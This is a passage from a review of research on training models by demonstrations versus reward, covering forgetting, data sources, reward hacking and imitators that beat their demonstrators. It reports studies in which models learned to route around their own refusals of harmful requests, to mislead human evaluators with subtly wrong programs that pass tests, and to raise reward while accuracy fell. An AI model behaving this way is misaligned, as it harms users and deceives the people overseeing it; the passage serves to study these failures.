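Training on solutions to a simple number puzzle improved the model's mathematics more than training on real mathematical solutions that left out the working. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned general procedures such as checking and backtracking. Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse on all four tests. Those solutions were of mixed quality and often skipped steps, so the result does not show that human demonstrations are worse in general. A solution that is good enough for a mathematician, who can fill in the gaps, can still be a poor demonstration for a model.

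The starting model also had to be capable enough to benefit. A version with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the same long worked solutions, improved little or got worse on every test, including mathematics.

After training on mathematics solutions with long working, the models complied with harmful requests more often, a change that mathematics scores would not show. Of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to such requests, 67.3 percent contained excuses for answering, such as that the answer was for educational purposes, compared with 31.0 percent after training on the same solutions without the working and 6.3 percent before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

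In a brief comparison, Ren and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO, using the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results for other skills were mixed. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, since the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. The SFT model also had the advantage of training on a larger model's solutions. Ren and colleagues tested whether skill in one subject carried over to others, whereas Chu and colleagues changed a rule within one task, so both sets of results can be right.

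### How far training moves a model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared what models forget when RL and SFT bring them to the same score on a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematical problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For SFT, stronger language models supplied the mathematics and chemistry answers, and another robot policy supplied the successful runs. Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best ones.

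As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task but lost much of their earlier ability. The loss was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline on other tests. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters did not improve the trade-off.

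How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this distance as

E[KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the average is over questions x from the new task. The measure does not use the old tasks at all. To test it thoroughly, they used a small network that learns to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. The network may name any digit of the right kind, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. It had previously learned to recognise items of clothing too, which made forgetting easy to measure.

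In this small task, the distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. The size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58 percent. For the language models, the distance explained 71 percent. (The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96 percent, which applies only to the digits.)

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used them as demonstrations. An imitator trained on these labels forgot less than the RL network. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, but it does when the demonstrator's answers are far from those the learner would have produced.

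RL stays close to the original model because it starts from the model's own answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A 40 percent of the time, B 10 percent and a wrong answer the other 50 percent. Keeping only its correct attempts leaves 80 percent A and 20 percent B. This new policy's divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If a demonstrator always answers B, a perfect imitator is also always right, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

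Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the policy closest to the old one among those that always succeed. The proof measures the divergence from the new policy to the old one, as in the example, while the formula above measures it in the opposite direction. In the digit task, the proof's measure predicted forgetting almost as well as the formula's (93 percent). Real neural networks do not meet all the proof's conditions, so RL only tends to stay close to the old policy.

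RL can still cause forgetting. The models that Song and colleagues trained on mathematics forgot less when training strongly penalized moving away from the original model, as this law of forgetting predicts.

Human reward does not prevent forgetting either, since OpenAI needed the extra text-prediction term when it trained InstructGPT on people's preferences. This may be because a reward of 1 or 0 stops changing a model once all its answers are right, while a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to more extreme answers. No one seems to have repeated the comparison in *RL's Razor* with people as judges.

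### Whose attempts the model learns from

Most comparisons of SFT with RL change both the source of the training data and the kind of training signal. SFT trains the model to copy someone else's answers, while RL uses a reward to train it on its own attempts (on-policy data). Either change could therefore explain a difference between the resulting models.

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four training methods on the chemistry questions.

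| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Imitation of its own correct attempts | GRPO |
| Other models | Ordinary SFT | SimPO |

SimPO, a preference method that makes correct answers more likely relative to incorrect ones, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Imitating the model's own correct attempts preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO. Forgetting therefore depended largely on the source of the answers and little on whether the model learned from mistakes. This contradicts a study by Lai and colleagues, also from 2025, which attributed RL's advantage to its use of negative examples.

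Imitating filtered attempts still requires a reward to pick out the successes. The experiment shows that the model can use this reward through plain imitation, but not that it could do without one. In another test, a new model imitated answers written by a model already trained with RL. Although it received only demonstrations, it balanced learning and forgetting as well as the RL model had. Imitation can therefore produce the same balance, but only after another model has reached it through reward.

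If the chemistry result holds for human judgements, judgements of a model's own attempts would protect its earlier skills better than demonstrations do. Preferences between two other models' answers would protect them no better than demonstrations. Developers often reuse fixed sets of preferences because they are cheap, and might lose this benefit by doing so.

The source of the data also affects generalisation. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on mathematical problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tests. The gap was smaller when the answers came from the RL-trained model than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of 70 percent of answers from the RL-trained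 model and 30 percent from Qwen3-14B worked better than either source alone.

Part of the gap may be a scoring artefact. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7 percent and the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 percent. Random guesses would score about 10 percent, so the imitator probably gave answers in a format the scoring program could not parse. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' 12-test averages.

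RL had also used more data, with eight attempts per question compared with one answer for SFT. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, it generalised almost as well as RL. When they added 98,000 incorrect answers to match RL's total number of attempts, SFT generalised as well as RL. The incorrect answers may have helped because many of their steps were still right. When 10 percent of the same total came from Qwen3-14B, SFT generalised better than RL.

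More answers also covered more ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each answer, and it found 138 methods. Larger training sets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often, and successfully, in other subjects. Hou and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that SFT fails on new problems that require a method rare in its data, while RL learns all the correct methods equally. The proof assumes the learner starts with no preference between methods, so treating them equally is also the smallest change it could make. With a real language model, RL may instead preserve the strong preferences the model starts with.

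In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that comparing SFT with RL is ill-defined until researchers state where the demonstrations came from. The SFT loss makes the given answers more likely, whether they came from a person, a stronger model or the learner's own checked attempts. These sources contain different information, so a result for one does not apply to the others. If RL benefits from a program that picks out rare successes, the fair comparison is with SFT on answers selected by the same program. Li and Liu report no experiments of their own, but the chemistry and mathematics results support their argument, since the same loss produced very different models when the answers came from different sources.

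That argument does not show that the signals are interchangeable. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, most of the best training data came from a model that had already learned from reward. A person who writes demonstrations from scratch has no such model to copy, and no one in these studies asked people to write eight solutions to each problem.

### New abilities or likelier ones

If reward only makes a model do more often what it already does sometimes, the obvious source of new behaviour is demonstrations. One way to test whether reward is limited in this way is to give the original model many attempts at a problem. Suppose it solves the problem 1 percent of the time and the RL version solves it 60 percent of the time. In 256 attempts, the original has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once, so RL has made an existing ability more reliable. If the original never succeeds, RL may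 have added a new ability.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025) as evidence that SFT can increase the number of problems a model can solve at all. It also cites them for the common view that SFT supplies basic reasoning behaviour, which RL then refines.

Li and Liu explain how refinement alone can look like a new ability. When RL penalizes moving away from the original model with strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, and a common wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0. With β at 0.2, the correct answer is still less than a third as likely as the wrong one. With β at 0.1, it is 44 times as likely. The model's score jumps from almost zero to almost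 perfect, although the original model could already produce the answer.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so Li and Liu count a behaviour as reachable only if the model can produce it within a practical number of attempts. A person can judge far fewer attempts than a program can check. This leaves more behaviour out of reach for an agent that learns from human reward, and demonstrations can contribute more.

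Defenders of RL object that it is often easier to recognise a correct answer than to demonstrate the best way of finding one, so reward can lead a model to strategies that nobody has shown it. Li and Liu agree that this happens, but attribute it to mechanisms used alongside the reward, such as search, tools and feedback on intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues similarly think that RL often improves behaviour the model can already produce, but that strong guidance during RL can bring difficult lines of reasoning within its reach.

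In the ten-step task, an agent judged only at the end has practically no chance of finding the solution, but a person who judges every step can lead the agent to it without ever showing a correct action. The agent needs both the judgements and the chance to take back its mistakes, so it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them created the ability.

Demonstrations are harder to replace when the agent lacks something it cannot find by trying. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, practice with reward did not help the model with icons it had never seen. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes ReLIFT, which alternates RL with SFT on the hardest questions. According to the survey, this lets models acquire abilities that RL alone does not give them.

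The most useful demonstrations show answers the model would almost never have produced itself. If the forgetting law holds for these demonstrations, they also cause the model to lose the most skills, because imitating unlikely answers moves it furthest from where it started. A developer could limit this loss by using demonstrations only for what the model cannot learn to do through reward, and using reward for everything it already does occasionally.

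## When the two disagree, and tasks that no one can demonstrate

A developer who uses demonstrations for one part of a task and reward for another assumes that both describe the same goal, but they may not. Suppose a woman brakes late at every junction but always prefers clips in which a robot car brakes early. She may be a poor driver who can recognise good driving. She may enjoy braking late when she drives but want a gentler ride as a passenger. Or the camera angle may make ordinary braking look late, so she approves only of cars that brake far too soon.

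### Why the data may not show which signal is wrong

If she is a poor driver, the agent should infer the goal from her judgements and treat her driving as a failed attempt to reach it. If she wants different things as a driver and as a passenger, both signals are accurate, and the agent should follow her judgements because she will be its passenger. If the camera misleads her, her driving is the better guide. The agent can't tell which case it is in from her recordings and answers, because they are the same in all three.

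Collecting more demonstrations and preferences would not settle the matter. Suppose she has a single goal and the reward depends only on how early the car brakes, with weight w. Her demonstrations determine only the product β_D w, and her preferences determine only β_P w, where β_D and β_P again measure how reliably she acts and judges. If the first product is −2 and the second is 1, one of the reliabilities must be negative, meaning she systematically drives or judges against her own goal. The fault is in her driving if w = 1 and in her judging if w = −1, and both explanations fit all the data equally well.

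*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes how an agent that learns from demonstrations alone could end up pursuing the worst possible behaviour. If it tries to learn a person's biases together with her goal, it can't tell whether she is maximising a reward or minimising its opposite, because both produce the same behaviour. Inverse RL avoids this by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the same paper's experiments, however, the error in the reward fell consistently as the model came closer to how people really behaved, across several kinds of bias and several environments.

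Some decisions do reveal the goals of people who make mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no choices under uncertainty, where an observer tries to learn how bad the person considers one kind of mistake compared with the other. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20 percent must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, an observer could not learn this ratio from her decisions. The paper proves that uncertainty makes the preference easier to identify, and that under some conditions an observer can identify it exactly even if the person decides imperfectly. The result covers single decisions, not long sequences of actions such as driving.

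Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone when each can rule out rewards that the other cannot. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so changing the environment may help more than changing the data source.

Combining demonstrations and preferences can fail because the agent's model leaves out something that matters to the person. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten preferences. One version of the robot used DemPref, which combines the two signals by Bayes' rule, but its model included only two of the three features that mattered. Its performance got worse with more preferences because it treated preferences about the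 missing feature as evidence about the other two. When the model included all three features, Bayesian methods did at least as well as the paper's own method.

### Acting without settling the conflict

An agent that cannot tell which signal is wrong can keep several possible rewards under consideration. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, or she may mention toast only to impress her friends. As with bold and timid driving, multiplying the likelihoods can give a meaningless answer.

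Alice's assistant also has to book her a flight. The choices are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. She has asked for the shortest flight, so the assistant infers that an hour is worth $9 to her. But she has usually bought cheap flights, and from that it infers that an hour is worth about 11 cents. If the assistant averages the two sets of weights, an hour is worth $1 and it books the $2 flight. But if an hour is worth $2 to her, which neither signal rules out, the $6 flight is best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the assistant to give some probability to every trade-off between the two extremes, and to ask Alice before it books.

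Asking about everything would make the assistant useless, so they also want the agent to act on whatever the two inferred rewards agree about. Elsewhere it can continue until an action would destroy an option. In state s, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ E[max(Q_r(s, wait) − Q_r(s, a), 0)],

where the average is over the rewards r that it considers possible, and λ sets how cautious it is. Comparing prices costs nothing under any reward. Paying for a ticket that Alice cannot return would lower the best result still available under some of them, so the assistant stops there and asks. This protection fails if both signals share the same mistake, because the agent then sees no conflict.

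### Flawed corrections and a flawed reward

When two signals err in different situations, each can make up for the other's errors, even if no one knows which signal is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a system called ICoPro. Its reward is a rough formula that a designer programs in advance, not a human judgement. A labeller also watches short stretches of the agent's behaviour and can name a better action for one state in each.

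ICoPro repeats three steps. First, the agent acts and receives corrections. Second, it trains on all the corrections so far, with the margin loss that DQfD applied to demonstrations. Third, it trains by RL on the programmed reward while still applying this loss, both to the corrected actions and to its own preferred actions in states without corrections. RL carries the effect of a correction back to earlier states, and the loss keeps the flawed reward from overriding the correction.

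In the main experiments, other trained agents acted as the labellers and corrected at most 1 percent of the agent's steps. The table gives average scores in seven Atari games with the larger number of corrections. For corrections alone, it shows the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Labeller | Reward alone | Corrections alone | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
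| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 20,030 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |

The combination did best in every game except Alien, where imitating the corrections did just as well. But these games hardly test a conflict between goals, because the labellers had trained on the same simplified reward that the new agent received. The corrections probably helped the agent learn faster instead of pointing it to a different goal. When Jiang and colleagues replaced some corrections with random actions, ICoPro still worked well as long as fewer than a quarter were random. Random mistakes are the easiest kind to overcome because they don't all push the agent the same way, whereas a labeller misled by the camera would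 make the same mistake every time.

A small test with people came closer to a real difference in goals. In a driving simulator, the programmed reward only penalised crashes, and people supplied 500 corrections. Trained on both, the agent learned to overtake at high speed, which it had never done with the reward alone. It still crashed in 22 percent of runs, compared with 41 percent for an agent that only imitated the same corrections. Jiang and colleagues leave open which kinds of flaw the two signals can have without making the combination fail.

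### Asking for the demonstration that is missing

Instead of waiting for corrections, a robot can look for gaps in what the demonstrations taught it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who carries a coffee cup across a table and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Their model gives each feature its own reliability:

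P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in trajectory τ, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θᵢ is.

The method, called ASQ, measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated runs where the feature did or did not matter, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. It infers the reward using the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the rest.

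In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations in which the demonstrator ignored one of four features, and it could request up to five more. Using ASQ, it recovered the reward better than when it asked about random features, and nearly as well as when the experimenters told it which feature was missing.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person tried three versions, in which the robot named the neglected feature, showed its current behaviour or gave no guidance before the demonstrations. Performance, measured as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible rewards, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

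Most of this advantage seems to come from how the robot used the demonstrations. Only the version that named the feature gave the new demonstrations extra weight for that feature. Without the extra weight, its result was −0.017, no better than the others. When all three versions used the weighting, the differences between them were not statistically significant. But the weighting depends on the explanation, since otherwise the robot has no information about what people were concentrating on. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the study did not test whether it could find the gap itself.

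ASQ finds features that a person neglected, but it would probably miss a consistent bad habit. A driver who brakes late at every junction does so at much the same distance each time, and ASQ treats low variation in a feature as a sign that the driver cares about it. A preference question about braking distance might expose the habit, and Merker and colleagues suggest comparisons as a possible extension.

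### How demonstrations limit reward hacking

A consistent error in the judge's reward is more dangerous than the same error in a demonstration, because RL searches for behaviour that earns more reward than it should. Automatically checked rewards have this problem too. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a language-model run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

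One defence is to penalise the agent for diverging from the imitated policy. Suppose the imitator would use some exploit in one run out of 10,000. Under the best policy for a penalty of strength α, the exploit appears in more than half of runs only if it raises the predicted reward by more than α log 9,999, or about 9.2α. If the reward model overrates the exploit by 5 points, the exploit appears in about one run in 70 when α = 1 and in most runs when α = 0.5.

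The penalty works even if no one knows what the exploit is, but it penalizes brilliant new strategies too. A strategy that the imitator would find in one run out of 10,000 also has to earn 9.2α of extra reward before the agent uses it most of the time.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits both effects. If the true return lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's distribution over whole runs has a divergence D from the imitator's, their average true returns differ by at most √(D/2). With D = 0.02, the limit is 0.1. An agent that starts from an imitator with an average return of 0.9 therefore cannot fall below 0.8, however bad the reward model is, and if the demonstrator was mediocre and the imitator averages 0.5, even a perfect reward model cannot raise the agent above 0.6. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a related pull towards weak demonstrations limited agents'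 performance in Enduro and Breakout.

Skilled demonstrators can also hold an agent back if they know things it doesn't, as the planning program did in Super Mario Bros. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives this difference in knowledge as one possible explanation for why agents sometimes do worse after imitating more intelligent teachers. It proposes adjusting the weight of imitation relative to reward during training, and tests this on 13 tasks, mostly navigation.

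Developers can also limit reward hacking without demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering an action's score when several trained networks disagree about its value, or when human annotators disagree about its reward. This would leave the agent free to depart from a mediocre demonstrator wherever the networks and annotators agree. But the method assumes that the reward is uncertain where it is wrong. If an exploit fools every annotator into giving it a high rating, they don't disagree and its score stays high, whereas a penalty for deviating from a policy trained on demonstrations would still apply.

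### The case for reward beyond human skill

If no one can do a task well, no one can demonstrate it well, so reward seems to be the only option.

1. An agent that imitates cannot do better than its demonstrators.
2. People can judge a performance that they could not produce.
3. RL can train an agent to produce whatever a judge rates highly.
4. Reward can therefore train skills that no one can demonstrate, and demonstrations cannot.

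Swamy and colleagues gave a formal version of the idea that judging is easier than doing. Their version is about how much data from people a network needs to learn to judge a task or to do it. It does not show that people's judgments are right.

### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

The first premise is false as stated, because a model trained only on demonstrations can outperform the people who gave them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in chess games between people. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a rating of about 1500, without any reward for winning.

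They did this by nearly always choosing the move they gave the highest probability. In the task of ten steps with four actions each, suppose the demonstrator picks the right action 70 percent of the time and each wrong one 10 percent of the time. An agent that copies these frequencies exactly succeeds in about 3 percent of attempts, as the demonstrator does, while an agent that always takes the most common action succeeds every time. With many demonstrators, this amounts to a majority vote at each step. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if every demonstrator contributes equally to every situation, an agent that copies the mixture exactly can never beat the best of them, so the gain comes entirely from favouring the most common action.

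Voting removes only the errors that people don't share. If most demonstrators make the same mistake at one of the ten steps, an agent that follows the majority always fails. A third chess model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than they did. Its data was less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. They say their results are not evidence that imitation can produce solutions beyond those of human experts.

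In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on the writings of simulated experts about an invented world. Each of the 100 experts knew 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any one question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

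Pooling can also work when experts share misconceptions, if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if the expert who is more accurate on a topic also tends to write more about it. A model may even combine two facts when no single expert knows both. If one expert knows where a poet was born and another knows which river runs through that town, the model could name the river at the poet's birthplace.

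Other imitators learn how much to rely on each demonstrator. The method in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation while it trains the policy. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 percent on average, and the policy could outperform the best demonstrator. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that an imitator may also apply an expert's method to problems far larger than the expert could practically solve.

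Two recent studies of creative writing compare models with expert writers when both are imitating the style of the same published authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 4,320 blind comparisons between passages by fine-tuned models and passages by expert writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges, and concludes that fine-tuning on good books can produce writing at an expert's level. A model that beats these writers has outperformed other imitators, but not necessarily the authors whose books served as its demonstrations.

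The weaker premise that imitation cannot supply what is missing from all the demonstrations combined still holds after these results. An agent therefore does not necessarily need reward just because the task is beyond any single person.

### Judges who cannot tell

The second premise holds for some tasks. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who has won, even without understanding either player's moves. But people often have to judge work whose faults they cannot see. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), about 54 percent of evaluators preferred a person's text to an AI system's, about 25 percent preferred the AI's, and about 20 percent were critical of both. Those who thought the AI's text at least as good had taken its fabricated evidence for real research data. The majority preferred the person's text partly because they mistook passages that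 wandered off the topic for coherent argument. The study used only one pair of texts, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

Training can also make a task harder to judge, because the agent can learn which faults people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people evaluated language models before and after RL from human feedback. In programming, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. These programs were less readable and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

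The third premise may fail even when the verdicts are accurate. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that predict new preferences well but lead to bad behaviour when an agent maximises them. As with the rankings in T-REX, a feature that only happens to accompany good behaviour can explain the preferences as well as the real goal does.

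Chess shows how much an agent can learn from reward when the reward is always correct. Zhang and colleagues' imitation-trained models reached a rating of about 1500, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, far surpassed earlier champion programs. However, AlphaZero's reward came from the rules of the game, so its success supports the argument for reward from the environment, not from human judges.

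With human judges, the outcome depends on whether the demonstrators or the judges make errors more often. Suppose demonstrators solve 80 percent of a set of problems correctly, and on 30 percent of the problems a judge would accept some wrong answer as readily as the right one. An agent that always wins the judge's approval could still get that 30 percent wrong. It would then be right only 70 percent of the time, less often than the demonstrators it was supposed to surpass, but would receive the same reward as if all its answers were right.
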